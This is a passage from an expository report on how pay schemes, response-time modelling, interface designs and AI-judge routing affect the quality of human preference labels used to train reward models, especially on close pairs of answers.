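Randomly reversed labels imitate real annotators poorly, because real annotators' mistakes may follow a pattern. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for such a pattern in PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100. They counted an annotator as inconsistent if the annotator's ratings of two similar prompts differed by at least 15 points. One annotator gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing.

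Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent half of annotators also rated harm about 13 points higher on average than the other half. If inconsistency were only random noise, the two halves should have given similar average ratings.

Part of this difference may come from the measure itself. Someone who rates almost everything near 100 will have a high average and can't be very inconsistent. The more consistent annotators are therefore not necessarily more accurate, and removing the others could replace one bias with another.

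The study measures inconsistency, whatever its cause. Annotators might have hurried, reacted to the wording or had no settled opinion. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inattention can't explain all the inconsistency, because some remained among people who passed attention checks. But a hurried annotator can easily pass these checks, so they are a weak test for haste. Annotators also rated single prompts, not pairs of answers. The researchers leave open whether removing inconsistent annotators would improve a reward model.

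### Learning from response times

Slow choices tend to come from close pairs, so response times could help a reward model learn how large the gap in each pair is. Sawarni and colleagues start from a consequence of the drift-diffusion model. If each choice of answer A counts as +1 and each choice of B as −1, the average choice divided by the average decision time equals v/b.

For the careful annotator on the close pair, the average choice is 0.46 and the average time is 23 seconds. Dividing the choice by the time gives 0.02, which equals 0.1 divided by 5. Response times are especially useful on clear pairs, where the choices are nearly always the same but the times still vary with the gap.

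In practice, most pairs have only one label, so the method can't average several labels for each pair. Instead, it trains a rough reward model and a model of the expected decision time, then trains a final reward model with a loss function designed so that small errors in the first two have little effect. This design also limits the effect of slightly misjudging the reading time, but large errors still matter. If the method counted 30 seconds of reading as deliberation, the careful annotator's result would fall from 0.02 to 0.009, and preferences between long texts would look weak.

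In simulations, the response-time method estimated rewards more accurately than the choice-only method. As the threshold rose from 0.5 to 2.5, its mean squared error rose only from 9.3 to 10.1, while that of the choice-only method rose from 13.1 to 20.2. The researchers also tested it on about 500,000 pairs of AI-generated images, but simulated both the choices and the response times from the drift-diffusion model. The results therefore show that the method works if people follow the model, but they don't establish whether people do.

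Echenique and colleagues use response times to estimate the average preference of people with different tastes, even if each person makes only one choice. They tested their method on real choices by 98 people between money today and $10 later. Its estimate scored about 0.998 for similarity to the true average preference, where 1 is a perfect match, compared with 0.994 using choices alone. The improvement is small, and the task involved almost no reading.

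Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, give a model a few of a new person's choices and ask it to predict the next one without retraining. They prove that using choices alone can leave an error that more examples can't remove, but that adding response times can. Their proof covers a simple one-layer model, so larger models might do better with choices alone.

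### What a deadline does to these methods

All of these methods treat a quick choice as a sign of a strong preference, which is a mistake if the annotator was only hurrying. Suppose a deadline halves the threshold b on some pairs. A standard reward model learns 2bv, so it halves the estimated gaps on those pairs. The method of Sawarni and colleagues learns v/b, so it doubles them. These errors only change the scale if the threshold is the same for every pair, but if it varies, they distort the comparison between pairs in opposite directions.

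Echenique and colleagues estimate the threshold from the data but still assume that everyone shares it. Their estimate depends mainly on the fastest responses, and they prove that if thresholds differ, the estimate approaches the lowest one as the data grow. If 90% of annotators had a threshold of 5 and 10% had a threshold of 2.5, the estimate would therefore approach 2.5. The method would then treat the careful annotators' long deliberation as near-indifference and give their choices too little weight.

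Reading time causes a similar difficulty. Echenique and colleagues show that even a constant delay makes their basic estimate of the threshold grow without limit. They provide a correction, but it does not cover reading times that vary from pair to pair, as they do with language-model answers.

A deadline can also make the threshold fall during a decision, so that slower choices are less accurate. This also breaks the method's assumption that choice and response time are unrelated once the gap and threshold are fixed.

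Echenique and colleagues suggest estimating a separate threshold for each group a developer can identify, such as people using the same interface or doing the same type of task. Developers could also group labels by deadline and pay scheme, if they record these along with the response times. Annotators within a group would still differ in caution.

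## Which ways of paying protect care on close pairs?

An annotator who has thought about a close pair for six seconds can choose now or keep going. In the earlier example, another 17 seconds would raise their accuracy from 62% to 73%. The table shows how much extra they would earn for those 17 seconds under different pay schemes.

| Pay scheme | Extra pay for 17 more seconds |
|---|---|
| $0.25 per pair | nothing |
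| A fee per pair that rises with the length of the answers | nothing |
| $17 an hour | 8 cents |
| A $0.25 bonus for choosing the better answer | 2.7 cents |
| A $0.25 bonus for agreeing with a careful annotator | 1.3 cents |
| A bonus for passing gold questions, all of them clear | nothing |

Annotators paid by the item also lose money they could have made on other pairs when they spend longer on a close one. With a fee of $0.25 and 30 seconds of reading per pair, a hasty annotator could earn about 12 cents in 17 seconds, far more than either $0.25 bonus adds on average. Raising the fee with the length of the answers makes long pairs pay as well as short ones, but annotators receive the higher fee even if they stop reading halfway. Only hourly pay makes up for the earnings lost by thinking longer, but annotators receive it even if they don't use the time to think.

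### Bonuses for accuracy

*Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* (Ho, Suri and colleagues, 2015) tested when bonuses improve work on Mechanical Turk. In the first experiment, 1,000 workers received $0.50 each to find 20 spelling mistakes that the researchers had added to an article. Some could earn another $1 by finding at least 75% of the mistakes that other workers found. Workers offered this bonus found 1.3 more mistakes on average than workers offered no bonus.

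Workers who received the extra $1 unconditionally improved by the same amount, but they cost $1.50 each, compared with $0.97 for those who had to earn it. Ho and colleagues think higher pay helped because workers feared rejection and had more to lose. When the researchers promised to accept anyone who found a single mistake, workers with no bonus found 1.5 fewer mistakes. The Latin typists in the earlier experiment stayed accurate after a similar promise, so workers don't always respond this way.

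The size of the bonus mattered more than the exact target. A 5-cent bonus had little or no effect, while targets of 25% and 75% worked about equally well. Workers who had to find "25% of the mistakes found by others" found 1.9 more mistakes than workers who had to find five, although the two targets were nearly the same. The first group may have worked harder because they didn't know how many mistakes were enough.

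Another experiment used a task closer to preference annotation, in which workers decided whether the two images in each of 20 pairs were identical or slightly different. A $1 bonus for getting 80% right improved accuracy more than an unconditional $1 raise. Someone who looks for longer is more likely to find the difference, just as an annotator who reads for longer is more likely to find a factual error at the end of a long answer.

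Bonuses didn't clearly help workers transcribe handwriting or accented speech. Slower workers were more accurate on the other two tasks but not on these. Ho and colleagues conclude that bonuses work only where extra effort improves the result. An accuracy bonus should therefore do more for moderately close pairs, where deliberation helps most, than for near-ties.

Laux, Stephany and Liefgreen (2024), in *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators*, compared a bonus with better instructions. They randomly assigned 307 annotators to six groups, each of which judged whether 100 building entrances were accessible to wheelchair users. The instructions were detailed rules, incomplete rules or a single vague standard. Half of the annotators could earn £3 on top of a base payment of £4.50 if at least 8 of 10 randomly chosen answers were correct.

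| | Accuracy | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|
| Vague standard | 74.9% | 2.56 |
| Detailed rules | 85.6% | 2.95 |
| No bonus | 78.2% | 2.47 |
| Bonus | 80.1% | 3.14 |

Annotators who could earn the bonus spent 27% longer on each image but were only about 2 percentage points more accurate. Those given detailed rules spent 15% longer than those given the vague standard and were nearly 11 points more accurate. Annotators with both the rules and the bonus were the most accurate, at about 87%.

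The comparison somewhat favours the rules, because the researchers used the same rules to decide which answers were correct. Rules are also less suitable for questions of taste. If an employer tells annotators to prefer the shorter of two good answers, they will agree with each other more often, but their choices will reveal less about what they like.

All of these tasks had right answers, so the researchers knew whom to reward. Annotators can also earn accuracy bonuses with little effort if an AI model suggests the answers. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) models workers who can either check an AI's output or simply accept it. If the AI is wrong 5% of the time, even perfect checking adds only 5 percentage points of accuracy. With a bonus of $0.25 per correct answer, checking would earn a worker at most 1.25 cents more per item on average.

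### Gold questions rarely test close pairs

Because most preference pairs have no known answer, employers often attach bonuses to gold questions, whose answers they know. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, analyse such a bonus with a principal–agent model, a standard economic model in which an employer sets the pay and a worker then chooses how much effort to make. The employer can't see that effort.

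One version of their model multiplies the score difference in the Bradley–Terry model by the annotator's effort, θ, which ranges from 0 (choosing at random) to 1 (full effort). Halving θ has the same effect on choices as halving the threshold.

The employer estimates θ from the gold questions and pays a bonus if the estimate is high enough. More gold questions make the estimate more precise, but if full effort makes the bonus almost certain, annotators can reduce their effort until they are only just likely to earn it.

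Liu and colleagues conclude that gold questions should have near-certain answers and look like ordinary questions. They suggest using the pairs on which a reward model is most confident. In an experiment on Prolific, 90 annotators each picked the safer answer in nine pairs, two of which were gold questions. Everyone could earn a bonus by getting both gold questions right. For half of the annotators, the gold questions looked like the other pairs. For the rest, they contained an instruction to select a particular answer.

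With ordinary-looking gold questions, annotators who passed got 92.2% of the other pairs right, and those who failed got 81.1%. With explicit instructions, the figures were 90.3% and 83.3%. Ordinary-looking questions may therefore identify careful annotators better, although the groups were small. The experiment can't show whether the bonus made anyone more careful, because the researchers offered it to everyone. It also provides no evidence about close pairs, because they chose clear pairs for the rest of the task too.

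A more serious drawback of using only clear gold questions is that an annotator who is still undecided after ten seconds can guess that the pair isn't one of them. They can then pick either answer without risking the bonus, so it gives them no reason to keep thinking.

Harder gold questions would reveal more about annotators' care if the employer could be sure of the correct answers. In the drift-diffusion model, a gold question gives the most information about the careful annotator's threshold when the gap is about 0.24, where that annotator is right 92% of the time. It gives about five times as much information as a question with a gap of 0.6. An employer could create harder questions by hiding an error near the end of a long answer. This would reward people for reading to the end, but it wouldn't test how carefully they weigh two answers with different strengths.

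### Checking annotators against experts or themselves

*How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies checks that don't require a known answer. In its model, an annotator judges a share η of pairs carefully and chooses at random on the rest. If an expert labels some of the same pairs, the two agree on each with probability (1 + cη)/2. The value of c is higher when both have clear preferences and the same tastes.

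On close pairs, c is small. If the expert and the careful annotator each choose the better answer 73% of the time, c is 0.21. An annotator who judges every pair carefully then agrees with the expert 61% of the time, and one who flips a coin on a fifth of the pairs agrees 59% of the time. An employer would need about 3,300 expert-checked pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the 5% level. On three of the four real datasets that Liu and colleagues examined, even an ideal test needed 100 to 500 pairs per annotator.

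They suggest showing annotators some pairs twice instead. The probability of the same choice both times is:

P(same choice) = (1 + η(1 − δ)) / 2

Here δ/2 is the probability that an annotator who judges a pair carefully still contradicts themselves. Liu and colleagues expect δ to be small, and use 0.02 in their main simulation of pay. This method doesn't penalise anyone for unusual tastes.

On close pairs, δ is probably much larger. In the drift-diffusion model, the careful annotator repeats their choice on the close pair only 61% of the time, which implies a δ of 0.79. Repeating the pair then gives no more information than comparing the annotator with an equally careful expert who has the same tastes. Repeated pairs are most useful when people disagree with each other but each has a firm opinion, and much less useful when the annotator is torn.

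Memory could also undermine the check. In the model, perfect memory of one's preferences is ideal, but annotators can remember a guess just as well as a considered choice. If the hasty annotator remembered and repeated half of their choices, they would be consistent on 76% of close pairs, which is more than the careful annotator would be after forgetting every choice. Waiting several days and changing the order of the answers would make it harder to repeat a choice from memory.

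An annotator who always picks the longer answer is perfectly consistent, so on close pairs a consistency bonus would pay them more than an annotator who weighs both answers.

Liu and colleagues also compare two contracts that base pay on such checks. One gives the annotator a single bonus for reaching a pass mark, while the other raises pay steadily with the share of checks passed. Both leave the employer worse off than if it could see effort directly, partly because risk-averse annotators need compensation for pay that depends on luck. With n checks, this shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n) under the single bonus and 1/n under the steadily rising pay. Going from 100 checks to 400 would therefore cut it to about 44% of its original size under the single bonus and 25% under the rising pay.

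Liu and colleagues illustrate these mathematical results with simulations, not with paid annotators. They also assume that annotators take the same care with every pair, so the results don't cover someone who judges clear pairs carefully but rushes through close ones.

### Payment for agreeing with other people

An employer can pay annotators for agreeing with each other even on pairs with no known answer. Ho and colleagues describe an earlier study by Shaw and others that tested four kinds of performance-based pay. Only a penalty for disagreeing with other workers made a significant difference, although the amounts were just 3 cents.

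Paying annotators for simple agreement can reward them for guessing what the majority will say. In an earlier example, 55% of hurried annotators chose the longer but worse answer. An annotator who noticed that it was worse would have a 55% chance of matching a random colleague by choosing it anyway, but only a 45% chance by choosing the better answer.

Payment rules called peer prediction aim to make honesty pay better. *Carrot and Stick* (Chen, Feng and Yu, 2024) proposes one for comparisons. Suppose Ana compares answers A and B and prefers A. Ben compares a third answer, C, with B, and Carl compares C with A. If A is good and B is bad, Ben is more likely to choose C than Carl is. Ana therefore earns a bonus if Ben chooses C and Carl doesn't, and pays a penalty if Carl chooses C and Ben doesn't. Otherwise, she receives neither. If she always said "A" without looking, the bonuses and penalties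 would cancel out on average.

Chen, Feng and Yu prove that honesty is Ana's best strategy if the others are honest, and that no other stable strategy pays more when everyone uses it. In data on people's preferences for sushi and music, honest reports earned more than false ones. *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement* (2026) applies a similar idea to complete rankings, and in its simulations honest rankings tended to earn more than random ones.

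The proof for comparisons covers people who have already formed an opinion and must decide whether to report it. It doesn't cover strategies based on something else that everyone can see, such as length. If all annotators chose the longer answer, their choices would be perfectly consistent, and they would earn more than if they had judged honestly but made some errors. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025) warns that payments that reward effort may also disadvantage people who have little time or don't know the task well.

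### Payment that makes skipping worthwhile

An employer can pay annotators not to guess on a close pair, rather than encourage them to think longer about it. In *Double or Nothing*, Shah and Zhou (2014) designed a scheme that lets workers skip a question by answering "I'm not sure". In their example, the reward starts at 10 cents and the task contains three gold questions. Each correct answer to a gold question doubles the reward, a skip leaves it unchanged, and any wrong answer reduces it to zero. A worker who gets all three right earns 80 cents, while one who gets two right and skips the third earns 40 cents.

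The employer can choose how confident workers should be before they answer. If this confidence level is T, each correct answer multiplies the reward by 1/T. Doubling the reward corresponds to a T of 50%, which is too low for a choice between two items because a random guess is right half the time.

Suppose the employer sets T at 70%, so that a correct answer multiplies the reward by 1.43. An annotator who has built up a reward of 40 cents reaches the close pair from the earlier example:

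| | Chance of being right | Average reward after answering | Reward after skipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful annotator | 73% | 41.8 cents | 40 cents |
| Hasty annotator | 62% | 35.6 cents | 40 cents |

The hasty annotator does better by skipping, which keeps an unreliable label out of the data. But thinking for another 17 seconds before answering would add less than 2 cents to the reward. The scheme therefore discourages guessing but gives annotators little reason to deliberate. It could also remove many close pairs from the dataset, although careful labels on those pairs are especially informative for a reward model. Shah and Zhou also describe a version in which workers say how sure they are, so an employer could keep the less confident answers.

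Shah and Zhou prove that their scheme is the only one that gives workers the right incentive to skip and pays the minimum to anyone whose attempted gold answers are all wrong. They tested it on nine Mechanical Turk tasks, such as recognising images and transcribing speech, with 35 workers per task under each pay scheme. Workers who could skip made far fewer errors on the questions they answered, at a similar or lower cost. On the multiple-choice tasks, the majority vote was usually more accurate as well. They call these results preliminary because workers had little time to learn how the scheme worked.

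Each of these tasks had right answers, and the proof assumes that any question could be a gold question. If annotators know that close pairs are never gold questions, they can guess on them without risk. Using moderately close pairs as gold questions would be harsh, because one mistake forfeits the whole reward. With three gold questions at a gap of 0.2, the careful annotator would lose the reward 32% of the time.

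### Paying for time

Under hourly pay, annotators lose no pay by thinking longer, and the employer doesn't need to know the right answer. As calculated earlier, careful labels on close pairs also provide more than twice as much information per paid second as hasty ones.

The employer gets this benefit only if annotators use the time to think. In the planet-search experiment, workers paid by the minute were idle more often than those paid per graph. Another option is to pay for reported time. A tool called Fair Work tops up workers' pay to a minimum hourly wage based on their own estimates of how long a task took, but Salminen and colleagues point out that workers can earn more by exaggerating the time or working slowly. Employers can monitor annotators' screens instead, but an annotator looking at two answers may not be comparing them.

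Piece rates avoid these difficulties. The employer knows the cost of each label in advance, doesn't need to track time, and pays skilled workers more per hour if they are faster. Salminen and colleagues note that some people think it fair to pay equally for equal output, while others think pay should reflect the time worked. Laux and colleagues add that payment per image would stop slower work from raising the employer's labour costs. The annotator would bear the cost instead, since someone who took 27% longer over each image for the same fee would earn 21% less per hour.

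An employer could combine hourly pay with a bonus for accuracy. Suppose annotators earn $17 an hour plus $5 times the share of checked pairs they get right. If the checked pairs were all close, the careful annotator would earn about 54 cents an hour more than the hasty one. The bonus must depend on the share of correct answers, because paying for the number of correct answers would reward speed again.

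This combination would still need some limit on average time, since annotators could keep raising their accuracy by working more slowly. It would also need gold questions that include close pairs. An employer could create these by collecting many unhurried judgments of each of a few pairs. If careful annotators are each right 73% of the time and share the same tastes, a majority of 25 would identify the better answer 99% of the time. At 25 cents a judgment, each gold question would cost $6.25, and the employer could reuse it with many annotators until they began to recognise it.

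## Which interfaces and workflows protect care on close pairs?

Annotators paid by the hour can still choose an answer after a few seconds and then sit idle. Employers can discourage this by changing the software, or by giving more time and annotators to the pairs that need them. Researchers have tested most of these designs on survey questions or on tasks with right answers. Only one experiment below compared interfaces for choosing between AI answers, and none reported separate results for close pairs.

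### Warnings to people who answer too fast

*Reducing speeding in web surveys by providing immediate feedback* (Conrad, Tourangeau and colleagues, 2017) reports six experiments with more than 11,000 people. If someone answered a question faster than 350 milliseconds per word, the software showed a message about their speed and let them reconsider. Among people who answered too fast at least once, those who received warnings answered too fast on 10% to 24% fewer questions than those who didn't. A single warning worked about as well as repeated ones.

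Slowing down did not make people more accurate overall. In the experiment with seven arithmetic questions, 22.6% of people in the warning group got at least six right, compared with 22.0% in the control group. Accuracy rose only among people with some college education but no bachelor's degree, from 16.0% to 22.2%. Conrad and colleagues suggest that extra effort didn't help the others because the questions were too easy for graduates and too hard for people with less education. This fits the drift-diffusion model, in which haste reduces accuracy most at intermediate difficulty. The evidence is weak, though, because the improvement was only just significant (p = .04) and accuracy fell slightly in the other two groups.

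The researchers also asked half of the people in that experiment to promise at the start to read carefully, and 99% agreed. Those asked to promise answered too fast on 2.0 questions on average, compared with 2.4 for the rest. Accuracy rose from 26.8% to 38.8% among graduates, but not significantly in the other groups. A promise takes only a few seconds, so employers could easily test it on annotators.

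A warning system for preference annotation would need a cutoff lower than 350 milliseconds per word. At 350, it would warn anyone who spent less than 5.8 minutes on a 1,000-word comparison, although reading every word at 250 words a minute takes only 4 minutes. A cutoff of 120 milliseconds per word, or two minutes for the same comparison, would catch skimmers without warning most people who read every word. But it would miss someone who reads both answers in full and then decides in six seconds, as the hasty annotator does on a close pair.

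### Minimum times

Software can also prevent people from moving on too soon. Revilla, Ochoa and colleagues (2014), in *Forcing respondents of online surveys to slow down*, tested three ways of doing this in Mexico, with 200 to 250 people in each group. In one, people had to stay on each page for a minimum time. In the others, the page appeared gradually, either in blocks (the question, then the possible answers, then the "next" button) or letter by letter. The table shows the groups in which the pace was the same for everyone, based on a reading speed of 250 words a minute.

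| | No control | Minimum time | Blocks | Letter by letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median length of survey | 23 min | 33 min | 33 min | 34 min |
| Gave one answer to a whole list of questions | 10.4% | 7.6% | 6.3% | 2.9% |
| Abandoned the survey | 35% | 40% | 30% | 31% |
| Complained about the speed | 8% | 29% | 32% | 41% |

People in all three groups were less likely to give the same answer to every question in a list, which is a sign of inattention, but the difference was significant only for the letter-by-letter display. People who saw the page in blocks also contradicted themselves less. These improvements were modest given that the survey took about ten minutes longer. In other groups, the researchers adjusted the pace to each person's reading speed, which usually made it slower. In these groups, 47% of people with a minimum time abandoned the survey, compared with 30% of those without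 one. Kapelner and Chandler (2010), whose Mechanical Turk experiment inspired this one, also found some better answers but more dropouts.

A gradual display can also backfire. In one question of the Mexican survey, people had to pick five options in each column of a grid, and the ninth row contained an instruction to select every button in that row. In the block version, the second column appeared as soon as someone had picked one option, so people moved on too early. Only 3% of the block group followed the instruction, compared with 24% of the control group. Similarly, if annotation software revealed answer B once the annotator had scrolled through answer A, some annotators might scroll without reading.

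Forced waiting improves a choice only if people use the time to think. Suppose the software makes the hasty annotator spend 23 seconds on the close pair after reading it, instead of the usual 6. Their accuracy rises from 62% to 68% if they keep weighing the answers, but stays at 62% if they look at their phone, and an employer who pays by the hour then pays for 17 idle seconds. In *5 Ways To Overcome Junk Data From mTurk*, Byrd quotes a worker who planned to "milk the timer" after losing pay for working too fast.

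Making people wait without a question to think about seems to have no effect on the quality of their responses. In *Worth the Wait*, 2,101 people completed a survey either with or without a compulsory 60-second break in the middle. The two groups did not differ significantly on any of five quality measures. During the break, people saw only a countdown and a picture of scenery, so the experiment tested the effect of rest.

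### Ties, uncertainty and skipping

An annotator who sees no difference between two answers but has to choose one can only pick at random. The software could offer a "tie" button for answers that seem equally good, or an "unsure" button for when the annotator can't tell which is better, perhaps because they don't know the subject. It could also let them skip the pair without labeling it.

A developer should keep ties and "unsure" responses apart, because only a tie is evidence that the answers are close in value. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that some survey respondents have no opinion but answer anyway, to be cooperative or to avoid seeming ignorant. When surveys add an "I don't know" option, the distribution of answers changes dramatically. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend excluding responses that don't reflect a preference, or giving them less weight. They treat weak preferences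 differently, because someone who would choose A in 75% of contexts still provides useful information.

Annotators may use a tie button often. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), annotators compared 96 pairs of final answers from AI conversations and marked 39 as equally good. In 72% of the other 57 pairs, they preferred the answer that an AI judge had scored higher. The study had no group without the button, so it can't show how many of the 39 were near-ties and how many were attempts to avoid a difficult choice.

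Under a flat fee, a tie pays as much as a choice, so annotators may mark ties to avoid effort. In the experiment on AI-generated annotations described earlier, people avoided the response that required extra work, which suggests that adding a step to ties could discourage careless ones. The software could ask anyone who marks a tie which answer they would pick if they had to. This would remove most of the time saved by a careless tie and record which way the annotator leaned. However, some annotators might avoid honest ties too.

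### Strength of preference

A strength scale keeps close pairs in the dataset and marks them as close. The drift-diffusion model can show how much this might help. Suppose an annotator weighs the close pair for exactly 23 seconds and then reports the balance of evidence. The table shows how much information about the value gap one label would carry, by the same measure as in the section on reward models.

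| What the annotator records | Information per label |
|---|---|
| The better answer | 13.5 |
| The better answer, or a tie if the evidence is within 2.5 of zero | 17.6 |
| The better answer, as "slightly better" or, if the evidence is beyond 5, "much better" | 19.8 |
| The exact balance of evidence | 23.0 |

Recording preference strength at two levels adds almost 50% more information to a label for the same amount of deliberation. Many developers lose this gain because they keep only the direction of the preference.

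The calculation assumes that annotators always use the same cutoffs and that the developer knows them, but annotators from different vendors used the same scale very differently in *HelpSteer3-Preference*. The gain also depends on deliberation time being fixed. An annotator who stops at a fixed threshold has the same amount of evidence after every choice, so they could judge the strength of a preference only by how long the choice took.

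Scales can also hide disagreement about close pairs. As James explains, weighted kappa, a measure of agreement, gives partial credit when two annotators nearly agree. On a six-point scale with equal steps, "A slightly better" and "B slightly better" are adjacent. With quadratic weights, this disagreement counts 1/25 as much as the largest possible one, even though it reverses the label used in training. Weighted agreement can therefore be high even when annotators often contradict each other on close pairs.

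*Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) avoids words such as "slightly" by asking which of two preferences is stronger. After judging two pairs, an annotator would say which choice was clearer. Annotators don't need a shared scale for this, but they must remember four answers. In the researchers' test of a realistic setting, an AI model supplied the labels, so it is unclear how reliably or quickly people could do this.

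### Displays that split answers into claims

Better displays could make close pairs easier to judge, which in the drift-diffusion model means a higher drift rate. *DxHF* (2025) tested one such display for preference annotation. An AI model splits each answer into short claims, each with one piece of information. The software links similar claims across the two answers, labels each link with a keyword, and shows claims in lighter grey if they seem less relevant to the user's question. Annotators can return to the full text at any time.

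The researchers recruited 160 people on Prolific, who each judged which of two AI answers was more helpful in ten conversations from HH-RLHF, five with a plain display and five with the new one. Their choices matched the original human labels 61.6% of the time with the plain display and 66.3% with the new one (p = .029). Participants took 18 seconds longer on average with the new display.

The true improvement may be larger, because some of the original labels are probably wrong. If a quarter are wrong, as *RLTHF* estimates for the whole dataset, a perfect judge would match only 75% of them. If the errors are also random, the participants' actual accuracy would have risen from about 73% to 83%. But the ten conversations may not be typical of the dataset, so a different ten might have given a different result.

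The experiment also can't show whether the display or the extra time made people more accurate. In the earlier example, 17 more seconds of deliberation alone added 11 points on the close pair. A third condition, with the plain display and 18 more seconds, would separate the two explanations.

The researchers did not group the conversations by how close the answers were, but the gain was larger (6.4 points) after they excluded people who rated their certainty highest. This is only indirect evidence about close pairs. The new display may have affected who was excluded, because the researchers asked about certainty after each choice and some participants said the display made them more confident. Other participants found the plain display faster and less distracting for simple questions, so an employer could offer the new display only for complicated pairs, which would also limit the extra time.

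AI help of this kind can steer the choice. The software fades claims that are less relevant to the question, so a dangerous aside in a cooking answer might appear in pale grey. The researchers report that people agreed more with the new display, which could mean that they made fewer mistakes or that they followed the same highlights. One participant warned that annotators who study separate claims might never read the text as a whole. To reduce these risks, the researchers kept the claims in their original order and close to the original wording.

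### Written reasons and discussion

Some employers ask annotators to justify their choices. Typing a 30-word reason at 40 words a minute takes 45 seconds, about twice as long as the careful annotator deliberates on the close pair. The time helps only if writing makes people reconsider, but someone who has already picked an answer can usually find something to say in its favour.

Reasons are more useful when someone with the opposite view reads them. *Cicero* (Chen, Bragg and colleagues, 2018) compared two ways of doing this on Mechanical Turk. Workers applied a set of rules to decide whether a sentence implied that a person had lived in a particular place. In one version, workers saw a written reason for the opposite answer and could change their mind. In the other, two workers who disagreed discussed the question in a live chat.

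| | One opposing reason | Live discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in accuracy | 6.8 points | 16.7 points |
| Average time per use | 14 seconds | 225 seconds |
| Payment per use | $0.05 | $0.50 |

Discussion raised accuracy about two and a half times as much as reading a single opposing reason, but took over 16 times as long, partly because workers had to wait for each other's replies. Reading one opposing reason is therefore much better value for an employer with a limited budget. Chen and colleagues found that when workers changed their answers during discussions, an argument had convinced them in 79% of cases, and they had learned something about the rules in 18%.

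Written reasons were less useful for selecting workers. An earlier team had recommended choosing people who wrote more complex reasons, but Chen and colleagues found that this had little effect and excluded many workers. After they improved the training, the complexity of a worker's reasons was not significantly related to accuracy.

All 23 questions were difficult, and each had an official answer. Discussion should also help annotators who disagree because one of them missed an error in a long text. If they disagree because their tastes differ, the more persuasive one may change the other's choice, and the developer then loses evidence about what people like. Recording each annotator's choice before the discussion would preserve that evidence.

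Discussion concentrates time on close pairs because only annotators who disagree take part. In the drift-diffusion model, two careful annotators disagree on 39% of close pairs (a gap of 0.1) and 1% of clear ones (a gap of 0.5).

### A quick first pass

An employer can also use disagreement between annotators to decide which pairs need more care, without asking them to discuss their answers. Suppose two hasty annotators judge every pair, and a careful third annotator decides the pairs on which they disagree. The table compares this with giving every pair to one careful annotator, assuming each person needs 30 seconds to read a pair.

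| | Close pair | Clear pair |
|---|---|---|
| Hasty annotators disagree | 47% | 14% |
| Accuracy, two hasty annotators first | 73% | 99% |
| Accuracy, one careful annotator | 73% | 99% |
| Total time, two hasty annotators first | 97 s | 74 s |
| Total time, one careful annotator | 53 s | 40 s |

The quick first pass takes almost twice as long as using one careful annotator and is no more accurate. When two hasty annotators agree, they have together gathered as much evidence as one careful annotator, so their answer is exactly as reliable. All the extra time goes to reading, because each additional annotator has to read both answers again. The first pass also misses 53% of the close pairs, because the hasty annotators agree on them.

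Letting the first annotator continue takes less time than adding another, because the first has already read the answers. On the close pair, a hasty annotator needs only 17 more seconds to reach the careful threshold. The software could ask for a second look whenever someone reports a slight preference, though an annotator who wants to avoid it can claim a strong one. Adding people makes more sense when the developer wants to know how much tastes differ, or when the first annotator lacks the expertise to judge.

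### Sending the clear pairs to an AI judge

The developer would save more if they could identify close pairs before anyone read them. An AI judge can score both answers for less than a cent, and a small difference in scores might indicate a close pair. People would then judge those pairs, and the AI would label the rest.

Suppose half of the pairs are close and half are clear, and the AI judges the clear ones as accurately as a careful annotator. Each clear pair sent to the AI saves 40 seconds of human time. If annotators spend those seconds on a close pair, their accuracy on close pairs rises from 73% to 85%. Even if the AI missorts one pair in five and guesses on the close pairs it keeps, overall accuracy on close pairs would be about 80%.

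There is little evidence that AI scores can sort pairs this well. In *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), three people voted on each of 400 pairs of responses from AI systems designed to act as caregivers. The difference between an AI judge's scores for the two responses had a correlation of 0.66 with the direction of the vote. The AI judge therefore usually preferred the same response as the people did, but this doesn't show that small score differences identify close pairs. To test that, researchers would need to compare the absolute score difference with how evenly the votes split.

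The AI's scores may also be least dependable on the hardest pairs. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that the scores AI judges gave to answers separately often conflicted with their direct comparisons of those answers, particularly on the harder of two question sets. Twenty graduate students who judged 50 questions from each set were also less consistent on the harder one, where one measure of inconsistency was 0.332, compared with 0.145 on the easier set.

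An AI judge can also be confidently wrong. If it misses an arithmetic error at the end of a polished answer, it may score that answer much higher, and the pair would never reach a person. Information about the question might help catch such cases. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a project in which AI judges label pairs after seeing up to eight similar examples from a set labelled with human help. The judges also receive notes on how objective and how controversial each pair is. A developer could use similar notes to send controversial pairs to people, whatever the difference in scores.

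The human annotators' guidelines in that project also covered the use of language models. Consulting a model can save time on technical questions, but an annotator who sees an AI's opinion before choosing no longer provides an independent check on it. Software could record the annotator's choice before showing the AI's view. Chen and colleagues used this order when they showed workers opposing reasons from other workers. A developer who uses an AI judge for clear pairs should also give a random sample of them to careful annotators, with the AI's verdict hidden. Otherwise, a bias in the judge, such as a preference for longer answers, could affect most of the dataset unnoticed.
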